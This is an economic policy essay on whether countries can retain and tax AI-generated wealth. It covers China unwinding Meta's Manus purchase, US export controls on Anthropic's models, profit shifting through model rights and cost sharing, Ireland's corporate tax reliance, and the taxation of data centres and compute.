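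These thresholds are a high barrier for a very valuable company. When investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion, a foreign partner would have needed to be worth more than $241 billion to bring Anthropic's shareholders below 80 percent of the merged company, and more than $643 billion to bring them below 60 percent. Few foreign companies are that large. A start-up can avoid the US rules by incorporating abroad on its first day, so they are much better at keeping mature companies than new ones.

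### How China undid the sale of Manus

Manus makes an AI agent that browses the internet and writes reports. Its founders built the business in China, with offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In the summer of 2025 they turned it into a Singapore company and laid off staff in China, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Meta bought it that December for $2 billion.

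Chinese regulators began investigating the sale within weeks. In March 2026, the authorities barred the co-founders Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao from leaving China, according to The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus*. On April 27, China's main planning agency prohibited the purchase and told all parties to withdraw. Its one-sentence order gave no reasons, according to OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026).

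The law firm O'Melveny notes that the order referred to the Manus "project" rather than a particular legal entity, and reads this as a sign that a foreign corporate seat will not put a company out of China's reach if its founders, technology or research have ties to the mainland. The founders' presence in China probably mattered at least as much as the wording. A government without the founders inside its borders would have found it much harder to undo a completed sale between an American buyer and a Singapore company.

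The sale was fully reversed. Tencent, ZhenFund, Sequoia China and other earlier shareholders bought Manus back from Meta for $2 billion, according to Caixin's *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵* (2026). Manus became independent again under its founders on September 1. In August, Now Finance's *中國傳計劃解除對Manus創辦人旅行禁令* cited a Financial Times report that China planned to lift the travel ban and that Xiao had told staff he would soon return to Singapore.

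China therefore stopped an American company from owning Manus, but it is less clear whether China kept much wealth. Meta got back about what it had paid, and Manus appears to be keeping its base in Singapore. Future gains will go to the earlier shareholders instead of Meta, and China can tax some of those shareholders more easily. The case brought China no obvious revenue, though the exit charge it introduced in July might bring some.

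A state that imposes a travel ban may also lose future companies. IBTimes UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal* quotes Duncan Clark of the consultancy BDA China, who concluded that "if you start in China, you stay in China". Founders could take that as a reason to start somewhere else. *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up* reports a chilling effect on founders and investors who had relied on moving to Singapore to raise foreign money. So a travel ban, like an exit tax, gives ambitious people a reason to leave early.

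### Can export controls keep the money at home?

The United States has shown that it can restrict a model's release at very short notice. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the licence requirement covered access by any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

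Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply and took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for everyone. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that they stayed offline for 18 days. The department withdrew the controls on June 30, after the company added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

It is unclear whether the order would have survived in court. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes it as an unprecedented use of laws on transfers of sensitive technology to stop people from merely using a model. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain* points out that export controls traditionally apply to items that move from one jurisdiction to another, whereas foreign customers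 usually access American models on servers in the United States. But a company may comply with an order before challenging it, which gives a government a lot of power even when its legal case is weak.

Blocking a model's release is a counterproductive way to retain wealth. If a developer would have earned $1 billion of taxable profit from foreign customers, a 21 percent tax would have raised $210 million, but a government that forbids the sales collects none of that tax. To retain the wealth, the government would have to let the company sell abroad while preventing it from moving the weights, the rights or the company itself.

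A government could also charge for permission to export. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for export licences. The same approach might work for a model that foreign customers cannot easily replace. Such a charge would be legally doubtful in the United States, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and it would push customers towards developers in other countries.

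Even a strict ban on moving model weights would not stop a developer from selling a foreign subsidiary the right to part of the income.

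## Can AI profits and model weights be moved to a low-tax country?

A developer can shift taxable profit to a low-tax country by selling its own subsidiary there the right to charge for a model, for less than that right is worth. Copying the model weights there does not move any taxable profit. Multinationals have shifted huge profits through methods like these underpriced sales. American developers now have less to gain from such sales, because the United States taxes income from foreign customers at only about 14 percent.

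### Copying the file

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about one terabyte. A connection that carries 10 gigabits a second can send it abroad in about 13 minutes.

Suppose an American developer sends a copy of its model's weights to Norway, where a subsidiary runs the model for European customers. The parent keeps the rights to the model and bills the customers $10 billion a year, so it only has to pay the subsidiary for running the servers. If the subsidiary spends $1 billion a year on this and adds a markup of 8 percent, Norway can tax a profit of $80 million. The rest of the profit belongs to the American parent.

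Suppose the parent company keeps the model weights in the United States and sells the European rights to an Irish subsidiary. The same servers in Virginia answer the same requests, but most of the profit is now booked in Ireland. Tax authorities therefore look at who owns the rights, who developed the model and who receives the payments, and the location of the weights matters very little.

### How the right to the income moves

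A parent can sell a subsidiary the right to earn money from a model outside the United States, or license that right for a yearly royalty. The lower the royalty, the more of the profit stays with the subsidiary. Facebook's Irish subsidiary paid its American parent more than $14 billion in royalties and shared development costs between 2010 and 2016, according to International Tax Review's *The IRS takes Facebook to court over its Irish tax structure*.

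Cost sharing goes further, because it covers technology that does not exist yet. Suppose a developer spends $10 billion a year on new models and expects 40 percent of the benefit to come from customers abroad. Under a cost-sharing agreement, the foreign subsidiary pays $4 billion a year and owns the foreign rights to every resulting model, even if all the engineers stay in San Francisco. It also has to pay an entry fee for what the parent had already built.

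Gidron, Wier and Zucman, in *Global profit shifting, 1975–2023*, describe two other ways to shift profits. Subsidiaries can trade goods and services with each other at distorted prices, or a subsidiary in a high-tax country can borrow from one in a low-tax country and deduct the interest. Borrowing this way could suit data centres, which need a lot of capital, although many countries cap interest deductions.

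### What is a model worth?

Almost every country requires companies in the same group to charge each other arm's-length prices, meaning the prices unrelated companies would have agreed. Suppose a developer expects its weights to earn $10 billion a year for five years, and could sell them to a subsidiary for either $40 billion or $15 billion. The home country taxes the developer at 21 percent and does not tax the subsidiary, which pays 15 percent abroad on its income minus the purchase price.

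| | Rights stay at home | Sold for $40bn | Sold for $15bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home tax | $10.5bn over five years | $8.4bn at once | $3.15bn at once |
| Profit left abroad | None | $10bn | $35bn |
| Foreign tax | None | $1.5bn | $5.25bn |
| Total tax | $10.5bn | $9.9bn | $8.4bn |

At a discount rate of 8 percent, $10 billion a year for five years is worth about $40 billion today, so the higher price is fair. At that price, the home country loses nothing from the sale, because $8.4 billion in tax now is worth the same as $2.1 billion a year for five years. At the lower price, it loses $5.25 billion.

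A developer with large past losses could sell at the fair price and still pay little tax. US law lets past losses offset up to 80 percent of taxable income, so a developer with $32 billion in losses would be taxed on only $8 billion of a $40 billion sale and would owe $1.68 billion. The sale would use up losses that could have reduced its later US tax, but it would need them less once the income was abroad.

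### Fifteen years to price Facebook

Valuing new technology is difficult, even for a court with years to do it. The US Tax Court's *Facebook, Inc. & Subsidiaries v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2025) describes a September 2010 agreement between Facebook and its Irish subsidiary to share development costs. The parent kept the rights for the United States and Canada, and the subsidiary got the rights for the rest of the world. Facebook valued the parent's existing technology, users and brand in the subsidiary's territory at $6.3 billion, while the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) valued them at $19.945 billion.

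In May 2025 the court upheld the IRS's method but found that the agency had used the wrong inputs. With corrected inputs, the value was $7.8 billion, according to Weaver's *A Tale of Two Wins*. The title of Bloomberg Government's *Facebook Mostly Loses on Intangibles Valuation in Tax Court* reflects the ruling on method, which will help the IRS in later cases, but Facebook won almost 90 percent of the disputed amount. A case about two other tax years is still open.

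The method matters for AI because it separates the normal return from the rent. It treats the subsidiary largely as an investor in future research, which should expect a return in line with the risk. Any profit above that return belongs to the parent, which supplied the technology. Facebook argued that this limit on the subsidiary's return made the rules invalid, but the court disagreed.

Other disputes have taken even longer. The medical device maker Medtronic and the IRS are still disputing royalties for 2005 and 2006, and in September 2025 an appeals court sent the case back to the Tax Court for the second time. Microsoft disclosed in 2023 that the IRS wanted another $28.9 billion in tax for 2004 to 2013, mainly because of how the company divided profits among its subsidiaries.

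### How much profit companies shift

The best-known estimate of profit shifting, in *The Missing Profits of Nations* (Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman, 2022), compares companies' profits with the wages they pay. It found that in Ireland in 2015, foreign companies booked $8 of profit for every dollar they paid in wages, while local companies booked about 50 cents. The method assumes that without profit shifting, foreign companies would make only as much profit per dollar of wages as local ones. If a foreign company pays $1 billion in wages and books $8 billion in profit, the method counts $7.5 billion as shifted.

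Multinationals shifted an estimated $616 billion in profits to tax havens in 2015, or 36 percent of the profits they booked outside their home countries. Gidron and colleagues have extended the estimates to 2023.

| | 2015 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Profits shifted to tax havens | $616bn | $1,038bn |
| Share of multinationals' foreign profits | 36% | 34% |
| Corporate tax lost worldwide | 8.4% | 7.6% |
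| Corporate tax lost by the United States | 14% | 7% |
| Corporate tax lost by the United Kingdom | 18% | 23% |

Some studies estimate that companies shift roughly 40 percent of their foreign profits. Gidron and colleagues put the shifted share of all corporate profits at about 7 percent. People often misquote these figures. Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI*, for example, cites studies as finding that companies shift around 40 percent of global corporate profits.

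Real differences between companies seem to explain little of foreign companies' extra profitability in havens. Tørsløv and colleagues checked several and found that heavier use of capital explains at most 10 percent of it. Microsoft may be more profitable than an Irish builder because it has better technology, but that technology is unlikely to have come from havens, where only 8 percent of the research staff at American companies' foreign subsidiaries worked in 2014. A separate calculation, based on unusually high royalties, fees and interest paid to havens, put shifted profits at $649 billion, close to the first estimate. This is good evidence that shifting is very large, though the exact amount is uncertain.

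Some other estimates are lower. *Global Profit Shifting of Multinational Companies* (Fuest, Greil and colleagues, 2025) uses reports in which more than 3,600 multinationals list their activities in each country. Its results imply a worldwide tax loss of less than $200 billion a year. *The State of Tax Justice 2025* (Tax Justice Network, 2025), published by a group that campaigns against tax avoidance, estimates a loss of $1.7 trillion over six years, or about $280 billion a year.

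Double counting can also inflate the totals. If an Irish subsidiary earns $1 billion and pays it as a dividend to a Dutch one, both may report it, so $1 billion of profit is counted as $2 billion. The economists Jennifer Blouin and Leslie Robinson found that correcting for this in American data cut one estimate of US losses from profit shifting in 2012 from 30–45 percent of corporate tax revenue to 4–8 percent. Garcia-Bernardo and Janský (2023) also removed double counting from company reports, but still found more than $850 billion of shifted profits for 2017.

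Hodge, in *The “Missing Profits of Nations” Mistakes Tax Competition for Tax Evasion*, objects to the whole approach. Most profit shifting is legal, and countries do set low rates to attract business, but legal arrangements can still reduce a government's revenue.

AI will make the wage comparison less reliable. If software replaces most of a company's staff, its profit per dollar of wages rises even if it shifts no profits. A highly automated foreign company in Ireland would look like a profit shifter next to a local company that still relies on employees.

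### What Ireland gains

Gidron and colleagues estimate that Ireland received $184 billion in shifted profit in 2023, more than any other country. At Ireland's standard rate of 12.5 percent, that profit would yield $23 billion in tax, and the country's corporate tax receipts that year were €23.8 billion. The comparison is rough because companies can deduct much of what they paid for technology rights, but it suggests that Ireland's corporate tax revenue depends heavily on profits earned from work done elsewhere.

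Receipts have grown quickly since then. Excluding back taxes that followed a European court ruling, Ireland collected €32.9 billion in 2025, or about €6,000 per resident, according to the Revenue Commissioners' *Corporation Tax* (2026). Foreign-owned multinationals paid 87 percent of the total, and purely domestic companies paid 7 percent.

Ireland's corporate tax receipts kept rising in 2026. The state collected €10.8 billion in November alone, helped by strong technology earnings and a new top-up tax that brings large companies to the 15 percent global minimum, according to The Irish Times' *Corporate tax surges to €10.8bn as new top-up rate feeds through* (2026). In September, the finance ministry had signalled that the year's receipts would far exceed its €35.3 billion projection, according to The Irish Times' *Ireland’s corporate tax cake gets bigger* (2026). The published totals do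 not show how much of this comes from AI. OpenAI and Anthropic both serve European customers through Irish subsidiaries, but the profit those subsidiaries keep depends on what they pay their American parents.

Ireland relies on very few companies for its corporate tax. *More concentration, more risk* (Cronin, 2026) estimates that three companies paid almost half of it in 2024. RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, names them as Apple, Microsoft and the drug maker Eli Lilly, and reports that the two technology companies paid almost 40 percent. The Irish Fiscal Advisory Council's *Supporting items Fiscal Assessment Report June 2026* (2026) warns that Ireland would run a deficit if the receipts the Council considers high-risk disappeared. A decision by Apple or Microsoft about where to hold its technology rights could therefore force Ireland to cut spending.

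### How countries defend their tax base

Many tax offices follow OECD guidelines, which since 2015 have given more weight to who developed, improved, maintained, protected and exploited an asset, and who controlled the risks, than to who owns it on paper. Suppose a Bermuda subsidiary with three employees provides $5 billion to train a model, while managers and engineers in San Francisco make all the decisions. The subsidiary would be entitled to a modest return on its money. At 5 percent, that is $250 million a year, even if the model earns $10 billion.

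A tax office can also revise a price after seeing what the technology earned. US law requires payment for a transferred right to be "commensurate with the income attributable to the intangible". The OECD guidelines have a similar rule for assets that are hard to value. If the actual results imply a price that differs by more than 20 percent from the company's price, the tax office can treat this as evidence that the forecast was wrong. The company can still defend its price by showing that nobody could have foreseen what happened. In the earlier example, a company that sold its weights for $15 billion and then earned the full $50 billion could face a bill for the missing $5.25 billion.

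A company cannot avoid these rules by giving the rights to a subsidiary in exchange for shares, because section 367(d) of the US tax code then treats the parent as if it received yearly payments based on how much the rights earn.

The United States has also reduced the tax advantage of moving profits and model weights abroad. Since January 2026, American companies have generally paid about 14 percent on what they earn at home from foreign customers, including royalties. They pay at least 12.6 percent on most of what their foreign subsidiaries earn, with a credit for most of the foreign tax. If a company sells the rights to its model to a subsidiary, the sale is still taxable at the full 21 percent.

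These rates change the result of the worked example. Suppose all $50 billion comes from foreign customers and the subsidiary is in a country with no corporate tax. If the rights stay in the United States, the company pays $7 billion in tax. If it sells them to the subsidiary for the artificially low price of $15 billion, it pays $3.15 billion on the sale and 12.6 percent of the remaining $35 billion, for a total of $7.56 billion. The move saves tax only if the price is below about $8.3 billion, roughly a fifth of what the rights are worth. Shifting income from American customers, which is taxable at 21 percent, could still save tax, but other US rules limit deductions for payments to foreign affiliates.

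Companies seem to have responded to earlier changes in this direction. In 2017 Congress cut the corporate rate from 35 to 21 percent and introduced the first versions of both lower rates. Gidron and colleagues estimate that the share of foreign profits American multinationals shifted to havens fell from more than half in 2018 to 41 percent in 2023, while the share for companies based elsewhere rose from 27 to 31 percent. This difference makes the US law a plausible cause of the American decline, though they call this analysis provisional. In 2020 Facebook moved the rights it had licensed to Ireland back to the United States.

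At the lower rate, the United States collects $1.4 billion on $10 billion of foreign income, instead of the $2.1 billion it would collect at 21 percent. Companies that would have stayed anyway get the same discount.

Countries that buy American technology may gain nothing when the profits return to the United States. The Windfall Trust says that Google pays over 80 percent of its corporate tax in the United States but earns less than half of its revenue there. The Tax Justice Network accuses American companies of shifting profits into the United States from the other countries where they operate. Whether that is abuse depends on where one thinks the profit arises. Under rules that assign profit to the place where the engineers work, most of the profit from a German customer's payment for an American model arises in the United States.

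### Models that age within months

A fair price for model weights depends on how quickly a better model replaces them. The earlier example assumed a steady income of $10 billion a year for five years. If the income starts at $10 billion but halves each year, the weights are worth about $17 billion. If it falls by 60 percent a year, they are worth about $15 billion, the same price that looked abusive in the earlier example.

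Because model weights lose value quickly, a company can easily defend a low price for them, but the tax office can also soon find out whether the company's forecast was honest. If income halves every year, more than three quarters of the five-year total arrives in the first two years, so an auditor who reviews the sale three years later will know most of what the weights earned.

The weights of one model are also a small part of what a developer owns. Nearly all of Anthropic's $965 billion valuation in May must rest on models it has not trained yet. If a subsidiary buys only today's weights, its income will disappear as customers switch to the next model. To keep moving profits abroad, a developer has to transfer the rights to future models, so tax offices should worry more about cost sharing than sales of weights.

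Starting cost sharing at a fair price would be very expensive for a successful developer. If 40 percent of Anthropic's value in May came from future foreign customers, the foreign rights would have been worth about $386 billion, and a 21 percent tax on that sum would be $81 billion. This estimate is rough, because the share price also reflects assets that a subsidiary would not receive, and past losses would reduce the tax. But the developer would find it hard to argue in court that the rights were worth a few billion dollars when investors had just bought shares at a price that implied far more.

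A start-up could do the same thing cheaply. If the whole company is worth $50 million, the foreign rights might be worth $20 million and the tax would be at most $4.2 million. As with exit taxes, the tax is lowest if the move happens before the company succeeds. The IRS can reassess the price later, but a subsidiary that really paid its share of the research for years would have a good claim to much of the profit.

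A founder can also put the parent company in a tax haven from the beginning. Delis (2025) estimated profit shifting by companies in 100 countries and found that groups with an ultimate owner in a haven adjust their profits most in response to taxes. If the engineers work in California, the American subsidiary still has to earn an arm's-length profit for their work, but the tax office has to prove how much that work is worth.

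### Who trains the next model?

Much of a developer's value lies in a team that knows how to train the next model and has enough compute to do it. US law used to make this kind of value hard to tax when a company moved it abroad. When Amazon moved its European business to Luxembourg in 2005, it valued the technology rights at about $255 million, while the IRS wanted more than $3 billion. An appeals court sided with Amazon in 2019, holding that the rules at the time did not require payment for assets such as an experienced workforce or growth prospects. Later cost-sharing rules are broader, and in 2017 Congress added goodwill and workforce to the legal definition of intangible property.

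These changes suit AI well, but they only cover value that the company transfers. If a developer moves 200 of its best researchers to Zurich and they train the next model there, Switzerland has a strong claim to the profit from that model. Taxing profit where the work is done is an effective way to stop companies from moving profits on paper, but it also gives them a reason to move the work itself. Moving a whole laboratory away from San Francisco's engineers and suppliers could cost far more than the tax it saves, though.

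Moving profits to a low-tax country would cost much less if AI systems did most of the research. Suppose AI agents run the experiments on servers in Norway while five managers in Dublin choose the projects and approve the budgets. The OECD guidelines would probably assign much of the profit to Ireland, because the managers control the risks. A company can move five managers far more easily than a laboratory, so a rule that assigns profit to the place where people make the decisions would be much easier to avoid.

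### When the weights are free

Some developers publish their weights under licences that let almost anyone use them. Any company with enough chips can then run the model for customers, and competition pushes the price towards the cost of inference. The developer therefore has no exclusive right to use the model that it could sell to a subsidiary.

Suppose a German company pays $10 million a year for a closed model that costs $4 million to run. Several hosts then offer an open model that works equally well for $4.4 million. The company saves $5.6 million, most of which had been rent for the closed model's owner. Germany could collect little from the licence fee, but it can tax whatever part of the saving becomes profit or wages there. It can't collect income tax on any part the company passes on to its customers.

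Open weights also limit what the owners of closed models can charge. If the closed model is better and saves the company $2 million a year more than the open one, its owner can charge at most $6.4 million, and its rent falls from $6 million to $2.4 million. The owner's home country can then collect less tax. Countries that import AI gain from cheaper models without taxing anyone, so their governments have a good fiscal reason to favour open weights, whatever they think of the safety risks.

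The AI industry still earns rent when model weights are free. If chips are scarce, chip makers and data centre owners can capture some of it by raising prices. Developers that publish weights may also hope to earn money from cloud services, advertising or a later closed model, and they can shift those profits abroad like any others.

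## Can governments tax computing power where it stands?

Governments can tax a data centre once it is built because its owners cannot move the building or its grid connection abroad. Loudoun County in Virginia expects $1.3 billion in tax from data centres this year (Sowers, 2026, *Virginia pushes back on data centers*), or about $3,000 per resident. But owners can put each new set of chips in another state or country, and most American states offer tax breaks to attract data centres.

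### What decides where a data centre goes

Power and fibre-optic lines matter most in choosing a site for a data centre, according to George Mason University's *Data Center Academic Report* (2022). Cooling water and favourable regulation also matter, while skilled workers are a secondary concern. Power has become harder to get since then. Data centres used about 4.5 percent of US electricity in 2024, and a projection cited in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (2026) has them using 9 to 17 percent by 2030. Permits are also a problem, since roughly 70 percent of Americans say they oppose having a data centre near them.

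Distance from customers matters less for AI than for many other online services. Light travels about 200 kilometres through glass fibre in a millisecond, so a request from London to Abu Dhabi and back takes at least 55 milliseconds. Someone who waits several seconds for a model's answer will hardly notice that delay. Training doesn't need to be near customers, but its chips constantly exchange results, so developers want a lot of power in one place, while they can spread inference over many smaller sites.

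Governments further restrict where companies can locate computing power. Some require companies to process sensitive data within the country, which keeps part of inference there. The United States requires licences to export its most advanced chips to many countries, so a country with cheap electricity and no taxes may still be unable to get enough chips to fill a data centre.

### Before and after construction

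Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion, of which $6 billion goes on chips that last five years and $4 billion on a building that lasts twenty. If the owners need a return of 8 percent, they must earn about $1.5 billion a year to pay for the chips and $0.4 billion for the building, on top of running costs. They won't build if they expect to earn less than this $1.9 billion after tax.

Once the owners have spent the money, though, they will keep the data centre open as long as it earns more than it costs to run. A state could in theory take most of the $1.9 billion without causing them to close it. The main limit is that the owners could move the chips elsewhere.

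Investors know this, so a state that wants new data centres has to convince them that it won't raise taxes later. Virginia's sales tax exemption runs until 2035, with extensions to 2040 and 2050 for operators that invest and hire more (Wingfield, 2026, *Virginia Preserves Data Center Tax Incentive, Adds New Electricity Consumption Tax*). Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, told E&E News that investors want to know the rules years ahead, and that changing them partway through makes a state a less viable market (*Data centers used to be a prize. States are having second thoughts*).

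Chips' short lives protect investors to some extent. After five years, the owners of the example data centre must decide whether to spend another $6 billion, and they can spend it in another state. By then only the building ties them to the site, and it accounts for about a fifth of the yearly $1.9 billion. A state that overtaxes data centres can therefore raise more revenue for a few years before it loses most of what it was taxing.

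Some governments have already raised taxes on existing data centres. Washington State ended its exemption for replacement servers in July 2026 but kept one for new data centres, according to Venable's *Data Center Tax Incentives Under Pressure as States Reassess Costs* (2026). Robinson's *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks in $25 Million Boost* (2026) reports that the governor's office expected the change to raise $60 million a year. The governor now wants to end the exemption for new data centres too. Prince William County in Virginia raised its tax on computer equipment from $3.70 to $4.15 per $100 of value in 2025. The increase was expected to bring in another $18 million from data centres, according to WTOP's *Prince William supervisors near final approval for tax hike on data centers* (2025).

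### The contest between American states

A 6 percent sales tax on the $6 billion of chips would raise $360 million. A state that exempts the chips gives up that sum when the data centre opens and again each time the owner replaces them. If the owner replaces them every five years, the state gives up $1.44 billion over twenty years. *Cloudy With a Loss of Spending Control* (LeRoy and Tarczynska, 2025) puts the life of a server at two to five years. If the owner replaced the chips every two years, the state would give up $3.6 billion over the same period.

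Forty states subsidise data centres in some way, according to CBPP's *States Began Scaling Back Expensive Subsidies for Data Centers* (2026), and at least 14 do not disclose the cost. Where states publish the cost, it has often been far higher than they expected. Most of the latest figures in the table come from a June 2026 report by Good Jobs First, a group that wants to end these tax breaks, summarised in AutoInformed's *Data Center Tax Abatements Threaten State Budgets and You*. Most of the earlier figures come from Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Won Billions in Tax Breaks. Some States Are Balking* and TechRadar's *A torrent of states are repealing data center tax exemptions* (2026).

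| State | Earlier figure | Latest yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Georgia | About $330m (earlier projection for 2026) | $2.5bn (projection for 2026) |
| Virginia | $929m (2023) | $1.9bn (2025) |
| Ohio | $136m (projection) | $1.6bn (2025) |
| Texas | $130m (first estimate for 2025) | $1.3bn (projection for 2026) |
| Illinois | $10m (start of programme) | $370m (four years later) |

These costs have made politicians less willing to compete. CBPP counts at least 25 states where lawmakers introduced bills in 2026 to repeal or restrict the subsidies, and eight where such a bill passed. Only Maine repealed all its subsidies. The governors of Illinois, Massachusetts and Ohio paused their programmes, and Arizona's budget freezes its exemption through 2029 (Priest, 2026, *Data centers dominated 2026 session*). Most of these changes are partial or temporary, so states are still competing, though less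 than before.

Like Michel, the National Taxpayers Union's *Sound Policies Not Subsidies Data Center Equipment Tax Exemptions* (2026) objects to calling the exemptions subsidies, because states almost always exempt business equipment from sales tax. This is a fair defence of exempting equipment in general, but a weaker one of Virginia's rule, which generally requires an investment of at least $150 million and 50 well-paid new jobs. The argument against taxing servers also applies to companies too small to meet those thresholds.

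### Do the exemptions change where companies build?

People in the industry say tax incentives affect where companies build data centres. A broker at the property firm JLL told Fortune (2025) that for the largest operators, a state without incentives is often a "nonstarter". Uptime Institute (2026), which advises the industry, also calls incentives a key factor in where large US operators build. TechRadar cites an estimate that losing tax exemptions could raise the cost of a data centre by 7 percent or more.

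Official estimates of how much investment the exemptions attract differ widely. Virginia's legislative auditor, JLARC, estimated in 2019 that 90 percent of the investment by exempt companies would not have come to the state without the exemption. The Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts' *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (2025) attributes only about 30 percent to Georgia's exemption. Both figures depend heavily on judgements about what companies would otherwise have done, and neither comes from an experiment.

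A tax exemption can strongly influence where companies invest and still lose the state money. Wingfield reports that JLARC found Virginia recovered about 48 cents in state revenue for each dollar it gave up. If that figure assumes the exemption caused 90 percent of the investment, the return would fall to about 16 cents using Georgia's figure of 30 percent. Neither return includes the property tax that counties collect.

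These studies also provide little evidence on whether companies would leave the United States. If Virginia's exemption wins a data centre that would otherwise have gone to Ohio, Virginia may gain, but the country has given up tax revenue to get a data centre it would have had anyway.

### What local governments collect

Loudoun's data centres pay 45 percent of all local taxes, according to Loudoun Coalition's *FY 2027 Budget Overview* (2026). Data centres in neighbouring Prince William paid $293.7 million for 2024, 77 percent more than the year before, according to Prince William County's *2024 Data Center Revenue Report* (2025). About half of that was tax on land and buildings, and most of the rest was tax on computer equipment.

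The example shows why a county may welcome a data centre that costs its state money. Loudoun taxes equipment at $4.15 and real estate at $0.805 per $100 of value. If it valued the chips at 50 percent of their cost in the first year, then 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, it would collect about $374 million on the chips and $161 million on the building over five years. The state and other recipients of sales tax revenue would give up $360 million.

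Virginia's exemptions cost $1.9 billion in 2025, while the latest annual property tax figures for Loudoun and Prince William alone add up to about $1.6 billion. Sowers reports that opponents think the exemptions cost much more than the property taxes bring in, but the gap looks smaller than that. Most of the property tax, however, goes to a few counties, and residents of the rest of Virginia help pay for the exemptions.

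Loudoun has also come to depend heavily on data centres. A 10 percent fall in revenue from them would cost the county $130 million a year. In 2023 it created a fund to protect against such swings, and a recent proposed budget would add $47.7 million to it, according to Blue Ridge Leader's *Hemstreet presents proposed budget for FY 2026*. Because the chips lose value quickly, revenue could fall within a few years if owners stopped replacing them.

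### Ways to tax compute

The table applies several taxes to the $10 billion data centre, assuming it draws 200 megawatts around the clock. The property and electricity rates are Virginia's, and the tariff rate is hypothetical. The last column compares each tax with the $1.9 billion the owners need each year.

| Tax | Average revenue per year | Share of $1.9bn |
|---|---|---|
| Property tax on the building, 0.805% | $32m | 1.7% |
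| Property tax on the chips, 4.15% of falling value | $75m | 3.9% |
| Sales tax on the chips, 6% | $72m | 3.8% |
| Electricity tax, 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour | $19m | 1.0% |
| Tariff on imported chips, 10% | $120m | 6.3% |

Virginia adopted the electricity tax as a compromise after some lawmakers tried to end the sales tax exemption. It runs from July 2026 to June 2028 and raises at most $600 million a year. A new data centre can easily take more than two years to plan and build, so the tax falls mostly on data centres that already exist or are under construction. A legislative committee must recommend by December 15 what Virginia should do next.

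In the example, the electricity tax recovers only about a quarter of what the exemption costs. The tax is too small to be a strong reason to leave Virginia, unless investors take it as a sign of higher taxes to come.

At 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, data centres reach the $600 million cap once they draw an average of 6.2 gigawatts. Virginia refunds any excess in proportion to what each operator paid, as E&E News' *Virginia Dems clinch deal to tax data centers* explains. Beyond that point, another data centre would bring the state no extra revenue from this tax and would slightly lower the other operators' tax bills.

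An electricity tax is easy to collect because utilities already meter what they sell. But it also taxes data centres that store photographs or stream films, and an operator can lower its bill by buying more efficient chips. A tax on chips comes closer to taxing AI, but the state has to define which chips count.

A country that controls the supply of chips can also charge a fee on those it exports. Suppose the United States put a 10 percent tax on chips installed at home. A developer could save $600 million by installing $6 billion of chips in Canada instead. A 10 percent export fee on chips sent to Canada would eliminate that saving. Ramzanali lists both chip tariffs and export fees as options, although the US Constitution's ban on export taxes is an obstacle to export fees. Most countries import their chips, so they could not use an export fee.

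### The case against taxing inputs

*A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (Albrecht, 2026) bases much of its criticism on a result by the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees that governments should tax what people consume and leave the goods that businesses use in production untaxed. Suppose a drug company can test a group of molecules with either $100 of computing power or $110 of laboratory work. Without a tax, it uses computing power. A 20 percent tax on compute raises that price to $120, so the company switches to laboratory work. The same test now takes $10 more in resources, and the state collects no revenue from the tax.

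Albrecht also argues that the tax compounds through the supply chain, and compares it to a 10 percent tariff on car parts that becomes a 30 percent tax on the finished car. Michel's *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas* makes a similar argument and adds that the hidden tax would vary with the number of production stages. The tariff comparison seems exaggerated for a tax that a state charges only once. Anthropic spends 58 cents of each dollar of revenue on compute, so a 10 percent tax on compute, passed on in full, would raise its prices by 5.8 percent. The costs of a law firm that spends 5 percent of its budget on AI would then rise by about 0.3 percent. Markups would add somewhat to these increases, and the effect would grow if AI became an important input at every stage of production.

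The Diamond–Mirrlees result also assumes that the government can tax final consumption freely, and that it either taxes away pure profits or has none to tax. If a foreign company earns a large rent from a data centre and books it abroad, the host state may have no better way to tax that rent than by taxing the building, chips or electricity. This weakens the theoretical case against such a tax, but the tax would still cause the waste in the drug company example.

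Albrecht's practical objections are stronger. A narrow definition of compute would let companies relabel what they use, while a broad one would tax everything with a processor. He also expects that if only the United States charged the tax, training would move to Canada, the Gulf states or wherever else power is cheap and taxes are low. ITIF makes the same prediction, but it attributes companies' search for sites abroad to political resistance to data centres at home, so that search is better evidence about permits than about taxes.

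Michel thinks the tax base is too small as well as too mobile. He cites an optimistic projection of $1.4 trillion in AI spending next year and notes that taxing all of it at 100 percent would not cover the federal deficit. That is a very demanding test. If the United States could tax all that spending at 5 percent without reducing it, it would collect $70 billion, nearly twice what Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Nvidia together owed in federal corporate tax for 2025. Some of the spending would move or disappear, so the tax would raise less than that, but the revenue could still be useful.

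In *Compute Tax* (2026), Bayesian Investor agrees with Albrecht that a hardware tax would be costly and would not suit normal times, but proposes it for an emergency in which AI has displaced many workers, better taxes already raise about as much as they can, and the government still risks a debt spiral. No government is in that position today, so the argument supports planning a compute tax rather than introducing one now.

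### When power is scarce

A tax is much less likely to drive a data centre away if its owners cannot quickly get power elsewhere. Suppose the $10 billion data centre would earn $2.5 billion a year after running costs, $600 million more than its owners need. One state can connect it now, while the best alternative site has to wait three years for power. Waiting would cost the owners about $1.5 billion in today's money. The first state could tax them nearly that much before they preferred to wait, so they would build there even without the $360 million exemption.

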